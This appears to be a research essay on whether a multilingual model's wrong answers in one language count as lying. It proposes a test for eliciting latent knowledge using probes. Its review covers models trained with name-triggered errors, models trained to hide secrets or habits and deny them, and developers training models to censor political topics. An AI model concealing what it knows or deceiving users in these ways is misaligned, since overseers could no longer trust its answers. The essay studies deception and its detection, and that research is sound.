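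The philosopher Roy Sorensen, prompted by the case of Pierre, suggested judging sincerity by comparing what a speaker says with the speaker's attitude to that sentence. Pierre would then be sincere in both French and English. Pepp replies that this fails for Kripke's Peter, who could use the same sentence, "Paderewski is musically talented", sincerely about the pianist and insincerely about the politician. That objection doesn't affect A, because A gives its two answers in different languages. So someone who thinks A has language-indexed beliefs has a fairly natural way to say which belief matters to its sincerity.

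An in-between believer can still be clearly insincere, as the professor's case shows. When a newspaper interviews her, she says that British universities are the best in the world, because she hopes to prevent cuts to their funding. It is unclear what she really believes, yet Pepp thinks she is clearly being untruthful. This is clear because she has consciously judged otherwise and has a motive for what she says. A has no obvious counterpart to either the judgment or the motive, so if A is an in-between believer, its answer does seem to be neither clearly sincere nor clearly insincere.

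If A has no beliefs, it can't lie, as *The MASK Benchmark* accepts.

### If intention does not matter

Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. One of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a frightened witness who gives false testimony to avoid revenge, knowing that nobody in court will believe it. Most of these philosophers put another condition in place of the intention, for example that the speaker guarantees the truth of the statement. A simpler rule, and one that is easier to apply to a machine, would be to count any mismatch between a model's internal state and its statement as dishonest. This changes some of the verdicts on A's answer "Sydney":

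| View of model A | Traditional definition | Any mismatch counts |
|---|---|---|
| One belief it can't always reach | A slip, not a lie | Dishonest |
| A separate belief for each language | Sincere but mistaken | Honest, if the Swahili belief is the one that counts |
| In-between belief | Indeterminate | Depends on which internal state researchers measure |
| No belief | The charge doesn't apply | Dishonest, if an internal state need not be a belief |

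The broad rule makes dishonesty easier to measure, but it no longer distinguishes lying from forgetting a name. It also makes the result depend on the measurement method. If a probe ranks Canberra first for a question in Swahili but the logit lens ranks Sydney first, the answer "Sydney" counts as dishonest under the probe and honest under the logit lens.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) proposes an intermediate definition. An output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, from its training data or the context, and if a trusting listener acting on it would help the model carry out its instructions. The definition doesn't mention belief. Under it, A's answer "Sydney" isn't deceptive, because although the truth about Canberra was available to A, the wrong answer doesn't help A do what the user asked. *Beyond Prompt-Induced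 Lies* (2025) is stricter and requires both a deliberate attempt to mislead and a belief that the model considers false.

### Mismatches in three languages

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, measured mismatches of this kind in English, French and Greek. They used 313 mathematical problems and 1,102 altered versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting something essential. One altered version says a town has 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents".

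The researchers trained a probe to tell from a model's hidden states whether a problem was solvable. A single probe trained on all the languages was never significantly worse than separate probes for each language, and was often better. This suggests that the models represent solvability in much the same way in each language. But the probes did best in English, and the advantage over Greek was statistically significant for four of the six models.

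Another language model then classified each written solution by whether it treated the problem as solvable. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this classification matched the probe's. The last two models have extra training in French and Greek respectively.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2 | 61.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
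| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| French-Alpaca 8B | 47.3 | 49.8 | – |
| Llama-Krikri 8B | 50.0 | – | 51.0 |

Five of the six models agreed with the probe slightly less often in English than in other languages, but the difference was significant for only one of them, Qwen3 4B. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. This is rather weak evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that models are less faithful in the language they are best at.

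A deeper problem is that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues had no independent way to find out what a model believed. They trained the probe on whether each problem really was solvable, and used that as a stand-in for the model's belief. A perfect probe would always give the true answer, so "agreement with the model's belief" would simply mean being right. With an imperfect probe, agreement still depends on accuracy. Let a be the share of problems the probe gets right and b the share for which the written verdict is right. If their errors are independent,

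agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.8, raising b from 0.70 to 0.75 raises agreement from 62 to 65 per cent. That increase is about as large as most of the differences in the table, and the model has become more accurate without becoming more honest. This could explain the Qwen models' results, because they were better at spotting unsolvable problems in Greek than in English when the prompt simply told them to solve the problem.

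The wording of the prompt also mattered far more than the language. On unsolvable problems, Gemma's agreement with the probe in English was 27 per cent when the prompt told it to solve the problem and 76 per cent when the prompt allowed it to say that there was no solution. In Greek, the figures were 29 and 79 per cent. A student who works through an impossible exam question because the paper says "solve" isn't lying about whether the question has a solution. The study counted any attempt to solve a problem as judging the problem solvable, even if the attempt failed.

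The results give some reason to doubt that answering in a weaker language generally makes a model less faithful to its internal states. But a model can judge whether a problem is solvable using only the information in the problem, while Model A has to recall a fact, so its difficulty in Swahili might not show up in a test like this.

### Why belief is hard to pin down

To show that a model is dishonest, researchers usually infer its belief from one context and assume it holds the same belief in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this assumption can fail. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini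 believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest.

Researchers who elicit A's belief in English and then judge its Swahili answers make the same assumption. The cases differ somewhat because telling Gemini that it is Qwen gives it a reason to change its mind, whereas asking a question in Swahili provides no evidence about Australia. But the language could still affect which belief is active.

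Smith and colleagues add that we can often work out what someone believes from what they do, if we know what they want. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. A helpful model that believed Sydney was the capital would answer "Sydney", but so would a model that knew better and wanted to mislead Swahili speakers. The second explanation is far-fetched for A because it is hard to see what the deception would achieve, but it is harder to dismiss in cases where a lie would be useful.

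People's actions can also reveal that they don't believe what they say. A chatbot that only talks has little opportunity to act against its words, so Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that carry out tasks. If A told a Swahili speaker that Australia's capital was Sydney, then booked her a flight to Canberra when she asked to visit the capital, the booking would be a reason to doubt that its answer was sincere. But A might have recalled the right city only because the booking website was in English.

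Some deceptive behaviour needs no plan. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just responding to the name. A's answer might be a similar response to Swahili. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

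A similar test would keep the Swahili question the same but vary whether the user could check the answer. For example, the user might mention having an atlas open at the page for Australia, which doesn't give the model the answer. A model that was trying to deceive would then have a reason to stop saying "Sydney", while one that couldn't retrieve the right answer should respond much as before. Mentioning an atlas might also make A more careful, so researchers would have to try it on questions where A has no apparent reason to deceive.

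These difficulties affect MASK even in English. In one of its scenarios, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. If it was, the false assurance was a character's lie and not a lie to the user. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered no.

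### Lesser charges

Even if A didn't lie, its answer might be at fault in another way. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what someone says without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the term can apply to a system with no intentions, if its training rewards it for sounding convincing whether or not it is accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents that can be bullshitters in Frankfurt's full sense. It also proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to the truth.

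The version in *The Polite Liar* suits those who think language models have no beliefs, because it concerns how a system came to produce its statements. It could also apply to A in only one language. If human raters checked A's English answers for accuracy during training but judged its Swahili answers mainly on fluency, A's training would have been indifferent to truth in Swahili.

We could look for signs of this in A's answers. Suppose that in Swahili it always named a country's most famous city. It would be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia, Canada, Turkey and Brazil, and its answers would not depend on which city was the capital. But Model A says "Canberra" twice as often as "Melbourne", which is far bigger, so Canberra's status as the capital seems to have some influence on its Swahili answers, though not enough.

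A second charge is that A is too confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true. By that standard, even a correct answer could be a lie. Model B says "Canberra" in Swahili only about half the time, so if its answer rates reflect its confidence, it should add that it isn't sure.

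Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, provide some indirect evidence that models don't become more cautious in languages they know less well. They had the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions translated professionally from English into Basque and three other languages. Human judges then decided whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, which excludes replies such as "I have no comment". These are the percentages for 100 questions:

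| Model | Truthful, English | Truthful, Basque | Informative, English | Informative, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 73 | 62 | 90 | 90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 48 | 97 | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67 | 34 | 98 | 88 |

Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, gave 33 more untruthful answers in Basque than in English, but only ten more uninformative ones. In Basque it mostly kept giving definite answers, but more of them were wrong. These figures don't measure confidence directly, because an informative answer can still contain a "probably".

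Truthfulness scores don't measure honesty. A version of Llama 3 70B that hadn't been trained to follow instructions scored 58 per cent for truthfulness in Spanish and 36 per cent in English. Calvo Figueras and colleagues explain that it gave empty answers more often in Spanish, and that the scoring counts these as truthful.

The third charge is that nobody warned the user. On the traditional definition, a lie has to be a statement, so an omission can't be a lie. MASK also excludes omissions. But failing to warn someone can still be wrong, and here it seems more reasonable to blame A's developers than A itself. A may have no information about how reliable its answers in Swahili are. Its developers can find out by asking it the same few thousand questions in both languages, and can then tell users about the difference or train A to mention it.

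A developer's honesty standard won't necessarily require this. Smith and colleagues note that xAI, which makes Grok, uses MASK in its risk management framework. If a company ran MASK on A only in English, it would learn nothing about A's Swahili answers. If it ran a Swahili version, it would mostly record that A had no belief, which doesn't count against a model's honesty. A could therefore do well on this standard in both languages while giving Swahili speakers the wrong capital 70% of the time.

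### Answers that suit someone's purpose

Some differences between languages are harder to excuse as mistakes. A model could have the same belief in two languages but be more likely to lie about it in one. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models for deceptive behaviour on software tasks, with prompts in Chinese and English. Overall rates of deception were similar in the two languages, but for some models the rates differed widely. So researchers can't assume that the results of an honesty test in one language hold in another.

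Political topics give developers a motive for such differences. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They looked for refusals and for answers that left out or played down important facts. They found some of this everywhere, but most was tailored to the developer's domestic audience. Model A's mistakes follow no such pattern, and nobody benefits from telling Swahili speakers that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

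Ko put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models and found the reverse pattern in three Chinese models, which did worse in English than in Chinese. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and avoid Beijing's standard phrases. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three and two, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. Ko infers that their developers deliberately optimised them to spread Beijing's account to English speakers.

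Dishonesty is a serious accusation, and these results are weak evidence for it. Two of the three differences depend on a single question. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which may have led the models to answer more as Taiwanese writers would, and the English questions contained no such cue.

We have stronger reason to think that Chinese developers deliberately shape political answers, whatever the language. Ko points out that Chinese law requires them to filter content that threatens state power or national security. Ko also cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model avoided sensitive topics in several languages, and models trained on its answers learned to avoid them too. This suggests that the avoidance came from training rather than from a filter added afterwards. But if a model avoids a topic in every language, its answers may be dishonest even though they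 don't depend on the language.

Deliberate training brings a case closer to lying because it supplies the intention missing from model A's case, though that intention belongs to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can lie to another person through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. Developers could likewise lie to users through a model if they trained it to say something they believed to be false and wanted users to believe it. This would be a lie even if the model had no beliefs. If the developers believed what they trained it to say, they would be spreading their own view, not lying, even if the view was false.

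The audience matters as well. The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks it is unclear whether people in a totalitarian state are lying when they have to repeat official claims that nobody believes, because everyone knows why they are saying these things. Users in China may similarly discount what a chatbot tells them about Taiwan or the protests of 1989. A user abroad who asks in English may not know to do this, so the same claim could be closer to a lie in English than in Chinese.

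Researchers would have to examine a model's internal states to show that it has an answer and suppresses it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and another in those of Qwen3 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government's positions. It describes a test in which researchers turn the feature up or down in 17 steps while the model answers 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Another model then rates how closely each answer follows the government's position and how much it censors.

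Researchers could use the same method to compare languages. Suppose the feature was more active when a question was in Chinese, and turning it down made the Chinese answer match the English one. The model would then have had the English account available in Chinese but been kept from giving it. That would be much closer to concealment than anything we know about model A.

It still wouldn't show that anyone intended the difference, because a model could pick up such a feature from its training text. Researchers could check by comparing the model before and after the developer's further training. If its answers in the two languages agreed before that training and differed afterwards, the developer's choices would be the likely cause. If they already differed, the difference probably came from the training text, as it may have when Nemotron answered differently about Taiwan in two Chinese scripts.

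## Using language-divergent answers to test methods for eliciting latent knowledge

When asked in Swahili for Australia's capital, Model A usually answers "Sydney", although its English answers show that it has learned the capital is Canberra. AI safety researchers worry about a more dangerous gap, in which a model has information that its answers don't reveal and that people can't check for themselves. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such information. Answers like Model A's might be useful for testing methods for doing this, because anyone can look up Australia's capital and check whether a method worked.

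### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary AI system that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. But a plan might end with the diamond gone and a convincing fake in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the fake somewhere, and in that sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

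An obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal states. People would provide the correct answers for simple situations in which they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator turns what the predictor represents into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

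If the people who label the training examples never make a mistake, the honest reporter and the human simulator do equally well in training. If the labellers do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters disagree only when people can't tell what happened, which is when people most need an honest answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training that depends only on feedback about a model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The model may instead learn to predict the evaluator's verdict, and its answers will differ from an honest model's only when the evaluator is wrong. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal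 states.

### Why tests are hard to build

To test a method for eliciting latent knowledge, researchers need cases in which a model gives a wrong answer even though it has the right one. These are hard to identify because a model that answers wrongly usually lacks the right answer. Christiano and colleagues similarly count a failure as clear only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

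Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases artificially. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". They trained eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. In one set, the error is to take a region's biggest city for its capital, the same mistake model A makes about Australia. A model trained on this set should deny that New York City is the capital of New York State when the prompt mentions Alice, and affirm it when the prompt mentions Bob.

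The researchers trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. With Alice, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. With Bob, the two answers differ. The score was the share of comparisons in which a probe ranked a true answer above a false one. As in Garg's formula, the researchers measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the score recovered. The floor came from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from probes trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on difficult ones. The best average score was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so the probes recovered about three quarters of the gap. In the later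 layers, however, probes sometimes detected Bob's answer instead of the right one.

The questions about capitals provided very little information because the models had trouble learning Bob's error. The floor (0.89) was nearly as high as the ceiling (0.93), so a probe that scored 0.85 would have recovered minus 100 per cent of the gap. A more general problem is that some of the prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is the capital. If he does, "yes" is a true answer, and it isn't surprising that a model that gives it still represents the truth.

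Later tests more closely resemble cases in which a model conceals what it knows. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added models that use other secrets, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing them. Methods that read hidden states helped another model guess the secrets, but the most effective methods used only the model's text. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses 13 models trained to have hidden habits, which they discuss in their reasoning but deny in their answers. The reasoning is separate evidence that the denials contradict the models' own beliefs.

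In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviour they were looking for, which may make it unusually easy to find. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this by studying Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. They used 90 questions that two Qwen3 models often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly. When shown its own answer as though another model had written it, a model detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes did about as well as this method in one model and worse in the other. Any new test should therefore include simply asking the model.

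### What language divergence offers

Nobody trained model A to answer "Sydney" in Swahili, so its error wasn't planted either. The error is also easy to verify, whereas Casademunt and colleagues had to rely on other models to compile and verify their facts about censored topics. A's 95 correct answers in English are good evidence, obtained without a probe, that it has stored the fact.

The English check is essential because no method can elicit a fact that a model never learned. Afolabi and colleagues asked eight models questions about Nigeria in Nigerian languages, and letting the models answer in English changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points in each language. Many of the failures could well be ignorance, but the researchers go too far in concluding that a model that fails such a question in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. The question was still in Yorùbá and may have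 been a poor cue for a fact the model had stored.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the one proposed below. Eight open models judged 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English and seven other languages. The smallest model, Llama-3B, ranked true claims above false ones in 86 per cent of comparisons in English but only 52 per cent in Arabic, barely better than guessing. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 87 per cent in Arabic on claims outside its training data.

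On average, the models' own judgements scored 4.6 points lower outside English. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 2.6 points of this to weaker information in the hidden states and 2.1 to the model's failure to use the information that was there (the figures are rounded). To recover the second part, they shifted and rotated each language's hidden states to line up with the English ones. They calculated the shift and rotation from pairs of translated claims, using the truth labels only to choose the layers. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose to 84 per cent on new claims. A rotation can't add facts to a hidden state, so the Arabic states must already have contained most of what the model needed.

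A rotation computed from claims matched with their correct translations raised the average score outside English from 82 per cent for the unaltered models to 85 per cent. When the researchers used the wrong translations instead, the score was 62 per cent, so the improvement didn't come from just any disturbance of the hidden states.

These results are encouraging, but the averages cover all the claims, including those that a model judged correctly in both languages. The probes also beat the models' own judgements by 6.6 points in English, so some of their advantage is unrelated to language. And the models only had to judge a stated claim, whereas A has to recall a city. A test of elicitation should focus on facts that a model knows in English but gets wrong in another language.

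### A proposed test

Using Swahili as the target language, the test would go as follows:

1. Ask the model several thousand questions in English, a hundred times each, and keep those it answers correctly at least 95 times.
2. Ask each of these questions once in Swahili and keep the ones the model gets wrong.
3. Have the model translate each remaining question into English, and check that it can find the answer in a Swahili text. Drop any question that it fails to understand.
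4. Train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones in Swahili, using other facts that the model answers correctly in both languages.
5. For each test question, give the model the Swahili question followed by each of four candidate answers in turn, including its own wrong answer, and see which candidate gets the highest probe score.

In the second step, researchers should accept a correct answer in English. Von Rad and colleagues describe a model that retrieves "London" for a Spanish question but fails to produce "Londres". A method that recovered "London" there would have solved only a translation problem.

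A probe for capitals should be trained on several kinds of fact, including some about places. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, did little better than guessing on three other question sets and worse than guessing on a fourth. A new probe trained on the fourth set scored 99 per cent there, so the model did represent which answers were correct, but in a different direction. Training on several sets at once helped considerably.

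The choice of layer matters too, since probes in late layers may just track the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95 per cent of the best layer's improvement over guessing. If guessing gives 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to score at least 0.88. Researchers should choose the layer using only the training facts, before they look at the test questions.

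They would then compare the probe with four alternatives:

- Voting: ask the Swahili question a hundred more times and take the most common answer.
- Choosing: show the model the four candidates in Swahili and ask which is right.
- Translating: have the model translate the question into English and answer it there.
- A control model: train and test a probe in the same way on a model that handles Swahili equally well but doesn't know the test facts in any language.

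A suitable control model may be hard to find. Researchers could instead invent some towns and facts about them, then train two copies of a model on the same text, except that only one copy sees English sentences stating the facts. They would plant the facts but not the errors, because neither copy would learn to give wrong answers in Swahili.

### What the results could show

Here are five invented sets of results for 400 four-choice test questions. The figures show the percentage of questions for which each method picks the right answer, so guessing would give 25%. Each figure is uncertain by up to about five percentage points.

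| Voting | Choosing | Probe | Probe on control model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 78 | 32 | The probe detects knowledge that the model's Swahili answers don't show |
| 84 | 87 | 88 | 32 | Most errors are scatter, and voting corrects them |
| 10 | 35 | 78 | 75 | The probe mostly uses clues in the questions and answers |
| 10 | 35 | 30 | 32 | The right answer isn't in the hidden states, or the probe can't read it there |
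| 10 | 12 | 11 | 32 | The probe tracks the answer the model is going to give |

Translating should always score about 95, because the researchers chose facts that the model knows in English and questions that it can translate. We can use the same formula as Mallen and colleagues, with the control model's score as the floor and the translation score as the ceiling. In the first row, the probe recovers (78 − 32)/(95 − 32), or 73 per cent of the gap between them. In the third, it recovers only (78 − 75)/(95 − 75), or 15 per cent. Both probes have a raw score of 78, so they would look equally good if a study reported only raw scores.

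The result in the second row would be disappointing but is quite likely. Smith and colleagues want examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and a model whose answers are merely scattered is a poor substitute for a deceptive one. Researchers could then repeat the analysis on only the questions where voting fails, but there might be few of these, especially for the strongest models.

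To interpret the fourth row, researchers should test the probe on new facts that the model gets right in Swahili. If the probe fails on those too, it doesn't work in Swahili, and its failure on the test questions isn't evidence about hidden knowledge. If the probe succeeds, the right answers to the test questions are probably missing from that layer or represented differently.

The same check wouldn't help with the last row, because when a model answers correctly, a probe that detects the truth and one that detects the model's next answer give the same result. The low score on the test questions could mean that the probe learned the wrong thing, or that the model represents "Sydney" as the true answer when it works in Swahili.

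### Limits of the test

Nothing pushes model A to hide its knowledge, whereas a model that had learned to deceive its evaluators might represent the truth in a form that is harder to read, especially if its developers had used probes in training. Censored models are a better test in this respect, because their developers trained them to withhold information. Mallen and colleagues also had success with a detector that flags unusual internal activity, but it would be hard to test with language divergence, because a detector trained on normal activity in English might flag every question in Swahili.

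A second problem is that translation solves the task without anyone looking inside the model. Diskind and colleagues found that translation also helps when researchers don't know in advance which facts the model has stored. For the vault, there is no other language in which the system is known to answer truthfully about the diamond. The translation score is a useful ceiling, but we would learn nothing about how to deal with the vault from a method that works by switching the model into English.

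The test also can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because a reporter that predicted what a person with an atlas would say would answer "Canberra" and pass. To bring the test closer to the original problem, researchers could introduce a human mistake into the probe's training labels, such as marking the biggest city as the capital for some countries. They could then check whether the probe repeats this mistake on new countries whose capitals the model knows.

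The scoring assumes that "Canberra" is what A knows even while it is answering in Swahili. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's model of the world, since they give each agent only one such model. If A has a separate Swahili belief that Sydney is the capital, the test will fail a probe that correctly identifies that belief. Using a high score to argue that A has a single belief is therefore partly circular. Researchers can avoid this by claiming only that a method recovers information the model has, and leaving open what the model believes.

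### Necessary but not sufficient

A defender of the test can accept these limits and argue that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. If a method can't recover a fact the model readily states in English and is under no pressure to hide, there is little reason to trust the method on a model that does hide things.

This argument holds only if the fact is active while the model processes the Swahili question. In the vault, the predictor uses its information about the fake diamond to predict the video. But A's information about Canberra may stay unused in its weights if the Swahili question doesn't retrieve it. The hidden states would then contain no information about Canberra, and a method that reads them could fail this test but still work on the vault.

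Researchers could deal with this by using only facts that guide the model's other answers in Swahili. Suppose A says in Swahili that the capital is Sydney, but gives the distance to Canberra when asked how far the capital is from Melbourne. It would then be denying the fact while getting one of its consequences right, which is the sign that Christiano and colleagues look for. There may be few such cases. But if a probe worked on Swahili facts that A gets right and failed on these cases, researchers would have good reason to reject it before trying it on a model that might be concealing something.
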